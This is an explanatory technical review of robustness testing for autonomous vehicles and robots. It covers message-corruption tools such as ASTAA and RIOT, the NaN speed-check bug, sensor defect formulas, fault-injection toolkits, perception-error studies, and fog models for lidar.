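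The team usually did not corrupt timestamps, sequence numbers or version labels, because a component that received a corrupted one tended to reject the message or stop at once, which ended the test before it reached anything deeper in the component. But a tester who never corrupts a timestamp is likely to miss clocks that run backwards and components that accept out-of-date data, both of which *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) lists among the problems ASTAA found.

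ASTAA watches for crashes and hangs during the run, and checks the safety invariants either live or from a log afterwards.

### How NaN disables a speed limit

A program produces NaN when a calculation has no meaningful answer, such as zero divided by zero. A robot might calculate its speed by dividing the distance between two position reports by the time between them. If the same report arrives twice, the distance and the time are both zero, and the speed is NaN.

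If a program asks whether NaN is greater than 5, less than 5 or equal to 5, the answer is false every time. One robot that Hutchison and colleagues tested compared its speed with a limit. In simplified form, such a check looks like this:

```
if speed > limit:
    slow_down()
else:
    carry_on()
```

When the speed was NaN, its comparison with the limit was always false, so the software never detected excess speed and the robot kept accelerating.

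The check fails because it treats any speed as acceptable unless the comparison proves it too high. A better check lets the robot carry on only if the comparison proves the speed acceptable:

```
if abs(speed) <= limit:
    carry_on()
else:
    stop_safely()
```

Here `abs` removes any minus sign, which also fixes the fault described earlier in the vehicle that ignored its speed limit in reverse. With a limit of 5 metres per second, the two checks give these results:

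| Speed in the message | Original check | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | carries on | carries on |
| 7 | slows down | stops |
| −7 | carries on | stops |
| NaN | carries on | stops |

NaN also spreads, because any arithmetic with NaN gives NaN. Many robots smooth their speed readings, for example by adding 0.9 times the previous smoothed speed to 0.1 times the new reading. One NaN reading makes the smoothed speed NaN. Even if the next reading is a valid 4, 0.9 × NaN + 0.1 × 4 is still NaN, and so is every later value. One bad message could then disable the original speed check until someone restarts the program. The robot should check each reading before smoothing it. The test oracle needs the same care, because a monitor that reports a violation when "speed > 5" will also miss a NaN.

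Programmers still make this mistake. *Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless* (2026) describes a tool that analyses code for such errors. Nine of the 103 functions in its benchmark compare floating-point numbers, and none of the nine handles NaN properly. Two return a normal-looking answer when the input is NaN. In one function, the programmer's comment assumes that a false comparison means the input is within range. For *FlowFPX* (2024), researchers inserted NaNs into a library that solves differential equations. One NaN disappeared at a "less than" comparison, which changed what the program did next but did no harm because the program was already stopping.

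Very large numbers can trap a program in an endless loop. Robot software often has to bring an angle into the range from −π to π, and a simple way is to keep subtracting 2π until the angle is small enough. Near 10¹⁷, the standard 64-bit floating-point format can store only every sixteenth whole number. Subtracting 6.28 from 10¹⁷ and rounding to the nearest stored number gives 10¹⁷ again, so the loop never ends. A large enough angle made one of the team's test systems hang in this way.

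### Reducing a failure to its cause

When a test fails, applying the same rules again may not reproduce the failure. ASTAA therefore logs every message, altered or not, and the tester can replay the log.

A log may contain thousands of messages, most of them unrelated to the failure. ASTAA shortens the log by delta debugging. It removes a block of messages and replays the rest. If the failure still occurs, it discards the block. Otherwise it puts the block back and tries another, moving to smaller blocks when it can't remove any more large ones.

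If a log has eight messages and the failure depends on messages 3 and 6, removing either half of the log makes the failure disappear, so ASTAA restores both halves and tries removing pairs. It can discard messages 1 and 2, then 7 and 8. It then tries removing single messages and discards 4 and 5, which leaves 3 and 6.

Another program identifies which fields in the remaining messages contribute to the failure, and what values they must have to cause it. Some of these values may be ordinary. For example, an extreme speed might cause a failure only when the driving-mode field is set to "manual". A developer who sees both values can look for the fault in the code for manual driving.

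Developers cannot replay many systems with feedback in this way, so they have to work from the full log, which still contains a complete example of the failure.

### What the bugs had in common

Hutchison and colleagues analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of the 17 projects, because they did not have permission to disclose results from the other six. Three of the researchers classified each bug independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Some reports lacked detail, so the totals vary between questions.

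They could tell for 133 bugs what other messages the system needed before or after the bad one.

| Other messages needed | Bugs |
|---|---|
| None | 59 |
| Messages to start the system or put it into the right mode | 36 |
| Messages after the bad value, to bring out its effect | 14 |
| Both | 24 |

Seventy-four bugs, or 56%, needed some supporting messages. Later messages can matter, as in the speed filter, where the NaN causes a problem when the program uses the smoothed speed again.

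Most bugs took very little bad data to trigger. One bad value in one field, sent once, triggered 42% of them. Another 22% required bad values in several fields of a single message, also sent once. Only 12 bugs (8%) required bad data more than once. About 5% appeared without any bad data, usually because of a configuration error such as a library call in a format that a newer version no longer accepted.

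However, when the team reduced failures to their causes, they often found that 10 to 14 fields in the message had to meet some condition. Suppose a bug depends on 12 fields, and a random value has a one-in-ten chance of being suitable for each. A tester who builds messages at random will trigger the bug about once in 10¹² attempts. In an intercepted live message, 11 of the fields may already have suitable values, so the tester has to change only one. This is the study's best argument for interception, although it is based on the bugs that interception and log editing could find.

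Crashes and hangs revealed 100 of the bugs, or roughly 69%. This share would probably have been lower with better safety specifications. Some systems had none, and in those the testers could often detect bugs only through crashes and hangs. In the system with a written specification, as noted earlier, 64% of the bugs broke a safety rule without any crash or hang. The testers also inferred some rules from documentation and found 19 violations, most of which developers fixed.

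### Checking data on arrival

The team also asked which bugs a simple check on incoming data could have prevented. An input check tests one value at a time and can reject NaN, infinity, a negative length, or a speed the vehicle can't reach. A consistency check compares values that should agree. If a message gives an image's size as 640 by 480 pixels, it should contain 307,200 pixels. If it contains half that number, a program that relies on the stated size will read past the end of the data. Koopman and Wagner list undersized arrays and several kinds of buffer overflow among the defects ASTAA found.

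Configuration files need checking too. In one case, the starting values for the sine and cosine of an angle were both zero. An input check would accept each value, since zero is a valid sine and a valid cosine. But a consistency check would reject the pair, because the squares of an angle's sine and cosine always add up to 1.

According to Hutchison and colleagues, input checks could have prevented 58 bugs and consistency checks 40, while neither could have prevented 14. If no bug appears in both groups, checks could have prevented 98 of the 112. The reviewers judged this from the bug reports. A developer who adds the checks still has to decide how the system responds when one fails. Replacing one NaN speed with the previous reading may be harmless, but if the readings stay bad for two seconds, the vehicle needs to slow down or stop.

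### Limits of the evidence

NREC promotes ASTAA as a way to find safety problems that other tests and long field trials are unlikely to find, and Koopman and Wagner say that robustness testing commonly finds defects that extensive field testing missed. Both claims come from people who developed the method. Hutchison and colleagues, more cautiously, accept that their data cannot support a comparison with traditional techniques. They did not run ASTAA and another method on the same robots for the same number of hours, so the study cannot show how many of the bugs random inputs or a week of driving would have found. Johansson and colleagues' comparison of three kinds of bad value is closer to the comparison needed, but it concerns operating systems.

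ASTAA is also closed software, which prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. However, the makers of the tested systems confirmed reported bugs, so the bugs are probably real.

Most of the systems were prototypes. On the US Defense Department's scale of technological maturity, they generally ranged from level 4, a component that works in a laboratory, to level 6, a prototype demonstrated in realistic surroundings. Products already in use may have fewer such bugs, so the counts are a poor guide to how many remain in a commercial vehicle today. The team did, however, find similar bugs in mature libraries.

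### Can the bad value reach the component?

Developers sometimes dismiss a bug because they don't believe the input could occur. ASTAA found that one robot's software set no lower limit on an arm angle, so the arm could hit the robot's own base. The developers called the input implausible and ignored the report. They fixed the bug only after they accidentally triggered it on the real robot a few weeks later, which badly damaged an expensive tool at the end of the arm.

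They might have been right about another bug, though, and developers with a hundred reports need to know which to fix first. Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, in *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, propose a method called RIOT, which starts from a fault inside one component and looks for inputs to the whole system that trigger it. It has four steps:

1. **Robustness testing.** The tester runs the component on its own and feeds it bad values until it fails. This is much faster than running the whole robot.
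2. **Generalisation.** Delta debugging shortens the log, and the tester varies the important fields to learn a rule for which values cause the failure, such as "any speed above 1,000".
3. **Permeability analysis.** The tester varies the system's external inputs and sees which of them change those fields inside the component. Robots are noisy, so the tester compares these runs statistically with runs in which the inputs stay fixed.
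4. **Activation.** An optimisation program searches for external inputs that bring the internal values into the dangerous range. If one set of inputs produces an internal speed of 400 and another produces 700, the search continues from the second.

The team demonstrated RIOT on the Husky, a small rover made by Clearpath Robotics. They fed altered messages to the component that plans the rover's path until it crashed. Delta debugging reduced the log of a few thousand messages to a single update to the rover's map. The team then varied the update's fields and found that the component crashed when the product of two numbers in the update, x and y, was negative or very large.

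Permeability analysis then linked these numbers to the rover's velocity and to the destination set by its user. The search found that the rover's planner crashed if the destination lay in a strip along the lower edge of the map, with an east–west coordinate between −100 and 100 and a north–south coordinate between −100 and −80. These are mostly valid destinations, so a dictionary of exceptional values would not include them. Katz and colleagues estimate that random testing would need about 60,000 tests for a 90% chance of hitting the strip.

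But the team had changed the rover's code to make this work. The original software ignores map updates and sends the whole map each time, so the fault was present but no outside input could trigger it. The example, the only one worked through in the paper, explains the method well, but it doesn't show that the rover was dangerous as Clearpath supplied it. Developers still have a reason to keep track of unreachable faults, because what the team calls a minor modification was enough to expose this one.

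A successful search gives the developer a log that makes the whole system fail, which is hard to dismiss. An unsuccessful search proves much less, because the statistical analysis may overlook a weak connection or the search may stop before it finds inputs that cause a failure. RIOT's last two steps usually need a simulator for the whole system, while the first two need only the component.

### Newer tools

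Testers no longer need a specialised tool to intercept messages. *ROS Help Desk* (2025), which presents a system that helps people diagnose robot errors, also describes a small component for ROS 2, a widely used collection of robot software. The component takes over a camera or lidar channel on a simulated robot, then corrupts, delays or drops messages with a probability the tester sets. Its purpose was to create faults for the diagnosis system to find, so the paper does not show how many bugs such a component would reveal in a finished robot.

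Chur and colleagues describe several other newer tools that generate inputs automatically instead of relying on a fixed dictionary. RROSFuzz sends the same inputs to different versions of a ROS package and looks for differences in behaviour, which gives the tester an oracle even without a specification. PHYS-FUZZ generates inputs based on the robot's size, its path and the time left before a collision, so it can concentrate on situations where a navigation error would matter.

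In other work that they review, researchers used a tool called RoboFuzz to send a robot false distance readings consistent with its current position and surroundings. Such readings would pass an input check for NaN or impossible ranges, but they exposed faults in the control software that could make the robot behave unsafely.

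## Sensor defects as test conditions

A sensor defect here means a fault inside the sensor, its calibration or its software. A defective sensor often produces believable values, like the false distances that RoboFuzz sent to a robot. For example, a lidar on a loose bracket still reports a normal-looking road, but slightly rotated. An input check will rarely reject such data, so the tester has to know how each defect changes a correct reading and reproduce that change.

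### Formulas for the basic defects

Let x(t) be the true value at time t and y(t) the value the sensor reports. In the table below, a vehicle drives straight towards a wall at 10 m/s. The defect starts at time t₀, when the wall is 50 m away. The last column gives the reading two seconds later, when the true distance is 30 m.

| Defect | Formula | Size in this example | Reading at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
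| Bias | y(t) = x(t) + b | b = 0.5 m | 30.5 m |
| Drift | y(t) = x(t) + r(t − t₀) | r = 0.1 m/s | 30.2 m |
| Scale error | y(t) = k·x(t) | k = 1.02 | 30.6 m |
| Noise | y(t) = x(t) + n(t) | standard deviation 0.3 m | usually 29.4 to 30.6 m |
| Stuck value | y(t) = x(t₀) | – | 50 m |
| Dropout | no y(t) | – | none |
| Delay | y(t) = x(t − τ) | τ = 0.3 s | 33 m |

The noise n(t) is a random number with an average of zero, which testers often draw from a normal distribution.

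The stuck value is the most dangerous of these readings, although 50 m is an ordinary distance. Three seconds later the vehicle hits the wall with its sensor still reporting 50 m. How much harm the other errors do depends on the situation. A delay causes an error equal to the speed times the delay, so it is harmless while the vehicle and its surroundings stand still. A scale error shrinks as the wall gets closer. A bias of 0.5 m hardly matters at 30 m but could cause a collision during parking.

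Software can reduce noise by averaging readings. If the errors are independent, the average of n readings has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one reading. Nine readings with 0.3 m of noise give an average with 0.1 m of noise. Averaging does not reduce a bias, because the bias shifts every reading by the same amount.

Misalignment needs two coordinates. Suppose an object is x metres ahead of the sensor and y metres to its left, and the sensor has turned by an angle θ. The object then appears at

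x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ
y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

A sensor misaligned by 1 degree shifts the measured position of an object 50 m straight ahead sideways by 50 × sin 1°, or about 0.87 m. The forward distance changes by less than 1 cm, so a check on distance alone would not reveal the fault. At 100 m the sideways error is about 1.75 m, half the width of a 3.5 m lane. A car in the middle of the next lane could then appear to straddle the line.

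Which sensor defect does the most harm depends on what the software does with the data. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) applied eight defects to recordings of air pollution, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and road traffic, and measured how much worse forecasting programs performed. Altered values, especially noise, did the most damage in the air and turbine data, where the programs forecast one quantity. Missing or frozen readings usually did the most damage in the transformer and traffic data, where the programs forecast every quantity. When the programs forecast only one quantity from the transformer data, over the same forecasting range, altered values became the most damaging type of defect for all seven programs. None of these programs controls a vehicle, but the result is a reason not to assume that a ranking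 of defects from one system applies to another.

Accuracy with working sensors also predicted robustness to defects poorly. On the traffic data, the program with the smallest error on clean inputs had the second-largest proportional increase in error under the defect that affected it most.

### Onset, duration and recovery

A defect also needs a start time t₀ and a duration of D seconds. The tester applies the formula from t₀ to t₀ + D and passes on correct readings otherwise. ISO 26262 distinguishes permanent, intermittent and transient faults. A broken connector may cause a permanent dropout, and a loose one may cause intermittent dropouts on rough roads.

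The start time of a sensor defect can decide whether a test finds anything. If a ship's compass freezes while the ship holds a straight course, it still reports the right heading until the ship turns. A tester who ends the defect before the turn will record a pass without having tested how the ship handles a wrong heading.

A sensor's recovery from a defect can also cause problems. If a position sensor drifts by 0.1 m/s for 100 seconds and then returns to normal, the reported position jumps by 10 m. Software that rejects sudden jumps as implausible may reject the correct readings and keep its wrong estimate. When a delayed data stream recovers, it can skip to the newest reading, but it can also send the backlog in order, so that the vehicle keeps acting on old data for a while. The tester must therefore continue the run well after the defect ends.

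### Where the defects come from

The formulas describe how the data changes but not why. Possenti and colleagues reviewed the literature on cameras, lidars and radars and sorted the defects by root cause. One of their five categories covers outside conditions such as fog, rain, snow and glare. Here is one mechanism from each of the other four, with the closest formula.

| Category | Mechanism | Effect on the data | Closest formula |
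|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A lidar's laser diode ages and emits less light | The lidar no longer detects distant objects | Dropout beyond a certain distance |
| Calibration | Vibration shifts one sensor relative to another | Their measurements of the same object no longer line up | Misalignment |
| Software | A radar's built-in processor falls behind | The radar sends an outdated list of targets | Delay |
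| Combined | Heat bends a radar's packaging and turns its beam, while nearby surfaces reflect the signal | False targets appear and move with temperature | Misalignment plus invented objects |

The same physical event can fall under two headings. Heat counts as a hardware fault if it deforms a part, but as a calibration fault if it slowly shifts the sensor's calibration. Timing differences between sensors count as software faults because they come from the sensors' built-in programs.

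Calibration faults can develop gradually through ageing and vibration, or suddenly after a knock or a repair. Gradual faults are harder to notice because the vehicle keeps working while its sensor readings diverge.

The evidence behind the categories is uneven. Researchers have studied cameras far more than radars, and many of the radar studies concern weather and dirt. Possenti and colleagues created the combined faults by pairing single faults from the other categories. They present these combinations as plausible but give no records of them occurring in vehicles.

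### A toolkit for altering recordings

The 94 routines in Possenti and colleagues' toolkit follow the same categories.

| Sensor | Hardware | Environmental | Calibration | Software | Combined | All routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 15 | 13 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 41 |
| Lidar | 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 27 |
| Radar | 3 | 11 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 26 |

Most routines have four severity levels: mild, moderate, severe and extreme. Faults that are either present or absent, such as a crashed driver program, have no levels. A few levels are based on a physical formula. For example, if a fraction f of a radar antenna's elements fails, the routine reduces the signal by −20 log₁₀(1 − f) decibels. Losing a quarter of the elements reduces the signal by about 2.5 decibels, and losing half reduces it by about 6, which leaves a quarter of the signal power. For most other faults, the developers simply made the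 effect stronger at each level.

The same level of delay can last longer for one sensor than for another, because the four levels are set in frames (1, 2, 4 and 8) and sensors record at different rates. The camera and lidar in the developers' example data record ten frames a second, so an extreme delay lasts 0.8 seconds. The radar records four a second, so its extreme delay lasts 2 seconds. At 20 m/s, the car travels 16 m during the camera or lidar delay and 40 m during the radar delay.

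The toolkit applies faults in bursts, or unbroken runs of faulty frames. The tester can list the bursts in a file or let the program generate them at random until it reaches a target, such as a chosen share of faulty frames. For a fault that develops slowly, such as an ageing laser, the severity can increase from mild to extreme during a burst. A crack in a lens keeps the same pattern throughout the burst, while a transient fault gets a new random pattern in every frame. The program can also leave some frames clean at the start and end of the recording.

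Each frame has a label that records the fault, its category, severity and burst, and the affected part of the sensor. The label also records the random seed from which the program generated the pattern, so another tester can recreate the frame. Developers can use these labels to measure how quickly a fault detector responds and check whether it identifies the right cause.

To simulate a crashed camera driver, the toolkit repeats the last good image, but for the same fault in a lidar or radar it sends an empty frame. The repeated image looks like a stuck value and the empty frame like a dropout, and software may handle one well and the other badly. The lidar routines mark the artificial points they add by writing NaN into the fields for a point's timing and the laser ring that recorded it. If the software under test reads those fields, it may fail because of the NaN rather than the simulated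 defect. A fault detector trained on this data could learn to look for NaN, which a real defect might never produce.

The toolkit's developers have not yet used it to measure driving performance. They show altered data from Boreas, a public set of driving recordings, using one frame for each type of sensor. For some of the lidar and radar pictures, they tried 100 random patterns and chose the one with the most visible effect. They describe the examples as qualitative and say nobody has checked the severity levels against measurements of damaged sensors. They recommend treating results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures.

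Developers may also use such a toolkit to train their software. If the test then uses the same routines, a good result may show only that the software has learned those routines. Windmann and colleagues avoided this by training the programs on seven types of fault and scoring them on eight others. Training on faults made the programs consistently less sensitive on the traffic data. On the air and turbine data, it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, depending on the random seed.

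### Where to insert a defect

A tester can insert a defect at three points between the sensor and the planning software.

**Raw data** is what the sensor measures before its electronics process it. Most colour cameras record only one colour at each pixel and estimate the other two from neighbouring pixels. A dead pixel in the raw data can therefore discolour its neighbours, or the camera's processor may detect and repair it. Inserting defects into the raw data reproduces these effects, but it requires access to data formats that vary by manufacturer and may not be public.

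**Processed data** is what the sensor passes to the vehicle's computer, such as a finished image or a cloud of lidar points. Possenti and colleagues add defects at this stage because their routines then work with many public recordings. This makes the tests somewhat less realistic. A dead pixel added to a finished image is only a dot, so the tester has to imitate what the camera's processor would have done to it.

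**The list of detected objects** is the output of the perception software, for example "car, 40 m ahead, 12 m/s". A tester can delete the car, move it or add another without modelling any sensor. This is fast, and the same test works on vehicles with different sensors. But it covers only planning and control, so it can show what happens when the perception software misses a pedestrian, but not whether a cracked lens would cause that error.

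A tester can use these methods in sequence, first running altered images through the perception software to measure how often each defect makes the software miss a pedestrian, then deleting pedestrians from the object list at that rate in many more simulated drives. The errors should also have realistic timing, because missing a pedestrian in 20 consecutive frames is very different from missing her in 20 scattered ones. Researchers have built statistical models of such error sequences from the records of working perception systems.

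Possenti and colleagues describe earlier tools that each extended what testers could do. AVFI (2018) inserts faults into the sensor inputs, neural networks and other hardware and software of a car in the CARLA simulator, so testers can compare faults in different parts of one system. DriveFI (2019) searches for the faults with the greatest effect on safety, and its developers used it on industry-grade driving software. CarFASE (2023), an open-source tool also built on CARLA, covers attacks as well as faults. Its developers demonstrated it on the driver-assistance program OpenPilot by changing the brightness of images and adding black and white specks.

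FADE (2025) focuses on software that combines camera and lidar data. It distinguishes between damage inside a sensor and outside causes, and uses an automated search to generate tests. It can also insert faults into both sensors when one environmental condition would affect both. It does not cover radar, which the 2026 toolkit includes.

The toolkit has no routines for satellite positioning or inertial units, so it could not reproduce the inertial unit saturation that caused Schiaparelli's navigation error. Possenti and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which Matos, Durães and Cunha inserted noise and silent failures into simulated satellite positioning, inertial and lidar data.

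### Errors in the list of detected objects

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights to find out which perception errors cause collisions. They call any false perception a hallucination, whether it adds an object, removes one or puts it in the wrong place. The automated car started 250 m from the junction and had to find a gap between five vehicles that had right of way and came from the left at up to 54 km/h. Its control program predicted when the junction would be empty and adjusted the car's speed to arrive in the middle of a gap.

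In 8,695 runs, the control program received data with ordinary sensor errors. In the other 9,661, a module between perception and control could add one of six larger errors. The table compares each error with the ordinary runs. The odds are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one, and were about 0.01 for the ordinary runs.

| Error | Odds of collision compared with ordinary runs | Change in average closest distance |
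|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times | −1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.9 times | −1.85 m |
| Angular drift | 2.5 times | −1.72 m |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 times | −1.60 m |
| Delay | 1.8 times | −1.11 m |
| Linear drift | 1.5 times (could be chance) | −1.52 m |

Two of the names do not match the formulas above. "Linear drift" multiplied each vehicle's distance from the junction by a factor that stayed fixed during a run, so it was a scale error. "Angular drift" was a fixed misalignment of between 5 and 25 degrees. At 25 degrees, an object 50 m away is displaced by about 21 m, so the strongest settings represent a badly loosened sensor. Slow calibration drift would be much smaller.

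The direction of the misalignment mattered as much as its size. Turning the perceived scene 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by about 7, but none of the leftward angles raised the odds measurably. Nascimento and colleagues think this is related to the direction of the traffic and the layout of the junction. Testing only leftward errors would have made misalignment seem harmless.

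A delay of about 0.29 seconds had no clear effect on collisions, while a delay of about 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of one. There appeared to be a threshold, but the study tested no other delays, so it may lie anywhere between the two. Hiding or inventing the third crossing vehicle reduced the odds to about a quarter of the ordinary level. This, too, probably depended on where the vehicles were.

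The distance figures deserve more caution than the collision figures. The module added its error with a set probability between 1% and 50%, and in about half the runs it applied that probability only once, at the start. At 1%, roughly 99 in 100 of those runs should have contained no added error. Yet the average closest distance across the whole 1% group was 1.62 m shorter than in the ordinary runs, a bigger drop than the 1.52 m in the 25% group. Something other than the added errors probably shortened the distances. Nascimento and colleagues interpret the shorter distances under linear drift as a hidden risk that could lead to collisions elsewhere, but these figures only weakly support that interpretation.

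The odds of collision follow the pattern expected if the added errors caused the collisions. They were no higher than normal at error probabilities of 1% and 5%, but rose to 8.5 times normal at 50%. Errors that lasted for the whole run raised the odds more than intermittent errors did (3.9 times versus 2.3 times).

The experiment used a single junction and a deliberately simple control program. Its ranking of errors may not hold on a motorway, where there is no gap to wait for, or for a planner that brakes when a hidden vehicle reappears.

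### Deriving requirements for the sensors

Testers can also use tests like these to find out how good a sensor has to be, rather than whether a vehicle copes with a given sensor. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) try this for ships in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*. The team works at DNV, a company that certifies ships, and at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

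One study used closed-loop simulations in which a ship changed course to avoid another vessel. It added random noise to the other vessel's position before passing it to the collision-avoidance program. For each noise level, the study ran the same encounter 1,000 times and recorded how close the ships came and how often the avoiding ship turned by more than 10 degrees. It counted the turns because the collision rules call for few, clearly visible manoeuvres.

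In a crossing encounter, the average closest distance fell from 358 m without noise to about 330 m once the noise had a standard deviation of 8 m or more. In a head-on encounter, it fell only from 374 m to about 365 m, and the decline wasn't noticeable until the noise reached about 5 m. A requirement based on the head-on encounter alone would therefore have been too lenient. The number of turns also grew with noise.

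To turn such a curve into a requirement, the tester first decides what performance is acceptable. If the average distance in a crossing must be at least 340 m, the largest acceptable noise lies between zero and 8 m, and further runs can narrow it down. But an average is a weak criterion. If the distances are normally distributed with an average of 340 m and a standard deviation of 20 m, about one encounter in 40 will be closer than 300 m. Setting the requirement for the closest few per cent of encounters would be safer.

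Løvoll and colleagues did not set a figure for the sensors. They intended to vary both the error rate and the noise, but they present results only for noise. The simulated sea had no wind, waves or current, and they did not base the noise on measurements from real sensors.

The simulator's tracking program smooths out noisy positions, but smoothing does not remove a bias. A sensor with little noise and a constant 8 m bias could meet a requirement that limits only noise. A complete specification would also need separate limits for bias, delay, dropout and false or missing vessels, and ideally for some combinations of them.

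How much position noise is acceptable also depends on the collision-avoidance program. In the crossing encounter, the ship made about seven significant turns even without noise, which the team attributes to a likely weakness in the program. A different program might tolerate noisier positions. If the developers change the program, they need to rerun the tests because the old sensor requirement may no longer be right.

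### Redundancy and defects with a shared cause

Many vehicles carry several kinds of sensor so that one can compensate if another fails. If a camera fails on one trip in 1,000 and a radar fails equally often, and the two failures are independent, both fail on about one trip in a million. If a fault in their common power supply also disables both on one trip in 10,000, the risk of losing both rises roughly 100-fold, to about 101 in a million, even though each sensor on its own is almost as reliable as before.

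Possenti and colleagues note that programs that combine sensor data often assume independent faults and consistent measurements. This assumption works fairly well when sunlight blinds a camera but does not affect the radar. It holds less well for software and calibration faults. After a misalignment, each sensor appears to work correctly by itself, and giving more weight to one does not correct the geometry. Two lidars with the same faulty software may discard the same valid echoes. If the vehicle compares three sensors and accepts the majority reading, it will then reject the correct one.

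When two sensors disagree, engineers cannot tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong, but Schiaparelli's designers had planned only for a faulty radar. Researchers can make a similar assumption when they design a test. In one study that Possenti and colleagues review, they used radar as a fault-free reference for diagnosing cameras and lidars. This is reasonable if the radar is working correctly, but a knock to the front of the car could shift all three sensors.

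A test of redundancy should therefore include several sensors failing together. Six sensors with eight possible defects each give 48 single defects but 960 combinations of two defects on different sensors (15 pairs of sensors times 64 pairs of defects), so it is sensible to start with whatever the sensors share, such as a power supply, a clock, a mounting bracket or a software version.

A clock fault, for example, should delay every sensor that uses the clock by the same amount and at the same time. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit processes cameras, lidars and radars separately, so a tester would have to schedule matching bursts in each stream. Random bursts would mostly imitate unrelated faults that happen to overlap.

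Different faults also need different detection methods. Comparing sensors with each other can reveal misalignment, while checking timestamps and frame numbers can reveal frozen or late data. A vehicle may compensate for a defect without identifying it, by relying on its other sensors. It then passes the test, but nobody knows that it has lost its backup. The tester can check for this by leaving the first defect in place and adding a second.

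### Severity levels and how often defects occur

A severity level describes how strong a defect is, but rarely how often a defect of that strength occurs on real vehicles. In the tests by Windmann and colleagues, the strongest noise has a standard deviation equal to the normal variation of the signal, and the longest gap removes half of the input. They state that they took some guidance from reported faults, but set the final limits to make different datasets comparable, not to reflect how common such faults are. They also warn that equal severity on their scale may not mean equal physical damage in different kinds of sensor.

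Better figures are hard to get. Possenti and colleagues note that most public driving data with labelled sensor faults covers bad weather. Rare defects also take a long time to observe. If a defect appears once in 100,000 hours of driving, a fleet of 100 cars that each drive 2,000 hours a year will encounter it about twice a year. Repair records may show that a mechanic replaced a lidar, but not what its data looked like in the hours before the repair.

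Without field data on how often each severity level occurs, the percentage of failed tests can mislead. Suppose a car copes with a defect at the mild and moderate levels but fails at the severe and extreme levels, which is half the levels tested. If 90% of real cases are mild, 9% moderate, 0.9% severe and 0.1% extreme, the car would fail in only 1% of real cases. A car with the same test results would fail in most real cases if most were severe, which could happen if drivers notice nothing until the sensor is badly damaged.

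Testers can make their results more useful by reporting physical quantities. Readers can compare "the car failed to detect the pedestrian once the delay exceeded 0.4 seconds" with real delays measured later, whereas "the car failed at level 3" depends on one toolkit's settings. A manufacturer can then use the threshold and the delays in its own fleet's fault records to estimate how often the failure would occur.

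## Weather and lighting as sensors see them

Weather is easier to measure than damage inside a sensor. Meteorologists report visibility in metres and rain in millimetres per hour, so a tester can tie each severity level to a quantity that weather stations record every day. Using a driverless regional train as their example, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) write in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* that it is generally impractical to measure an AI system's overall robustness, but feasible to measure its resistance to specific, well-defined conditions.

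### Why cameras, lidars and radars fail differently

Cameras depend on light from the sun or lamps, whereas lidars and radars send out their own signals and measure the echoes. Darkness therefore impairs cameras but barely affects lidars and radars.

How much fog affects a sensor depends mostly on the size of the droplets compared with the sensor's wavelength. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) gives a droplet size of about 1 to 40 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Droplets of this size strongly scatter visible light, which has a wavelength of about half a micrometre, and the light from car lidars, at about 0.9 or 1.5 micrometres. A 77 GHz car radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, at least a hundred times the size of a droplet, so its signal passes almost unchanged. Raindrops are often a millimetre or more across, so heavy rain affects radar more than fog does, though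 the signal loss over the distances that matter to a car is usually modest.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Distant objects fade into grey | Distant points vanish, false points appear near the sensor | Almost no effect |
| Rain | Streaks, drops on the lens, reflections on the road | Shorter range, noisier distances, echoes from drops | Some loss and false echoes in heavy rain |
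| Snow | Flakes hide objects, white ground hides lane markings | Scattered echoes from flakes | Small effect, unless wet snow covers the sensor |
| Spray from tyres | A moving cloud hides the vehicle ahead | The cloud can resemble a solid object | Small effect |
| Darkness | Noise, blur, weak colours | Little effect | No effect |
| Low sun | Washed-out areas, flare, long shadows | Sunlight adds background noise | No effect |
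| Sudden change of light | Images too bright or too dark until the camera adjusts | Little effect | No effect |

A test of whether one sensor can compensate for another has to apply the same weather to every sensor. If a tester adds fog to the camera images but leaves the lidar data clear, the software may pass by relying on lidar data that real fog would also have degraded.

### A simple fog model for lidar

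If we divide a laser pulse's path of length d through fog into n thin layers, each layer removes a fraction ad/n of the light that reaches it, where a is the attenuation coefficient, measured per metre. After all n layers, the fraction left is (1 − ad/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−ad) as the layers get thinner.

Testers can use the same expression as the probability that a lidar point survives:

P(d) = exp(−ad)

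Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used this shortcut because full physical models were too slow to run on a moving car. For each point, the program calculates P, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and deletes the point if the number is larger than P. With a = 0.01 per metre, 61% of points remain at 50 m and 37% at 100 m.

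In fog, a more distant car returns fewer points for two reasons: the fog removes a larger share of them, and fewer laser beams hit the car, only a quarter as many at twice the distance. If a car returns 200 points at 50 m in clear air, it returns about 50 at 100 m. The fog model cuts these to about 121 at 50 m and 18 at 100 m.

In the shortcut, a only sets the severity. A value of a measured in real fog describes light travelling one way, but lidar light travels out and back, so the fraction left is exp(−2ad), which is 37% at 50 m and 14% at 100 m. A tester who leaves out the factor of 2 simulates fog half as dense as intended.

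The coefficient also determines visibility, the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its value in clear air. Setting exp(−aV) to 0.05 gives V = ln(20)/a, or about 3/a, so a physical coefficient of 0.01 per metre gives a visibility of about 300 m. Fog officially begins when visibility drops below 1 km (Mohamed and Huang, 2026, *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*).

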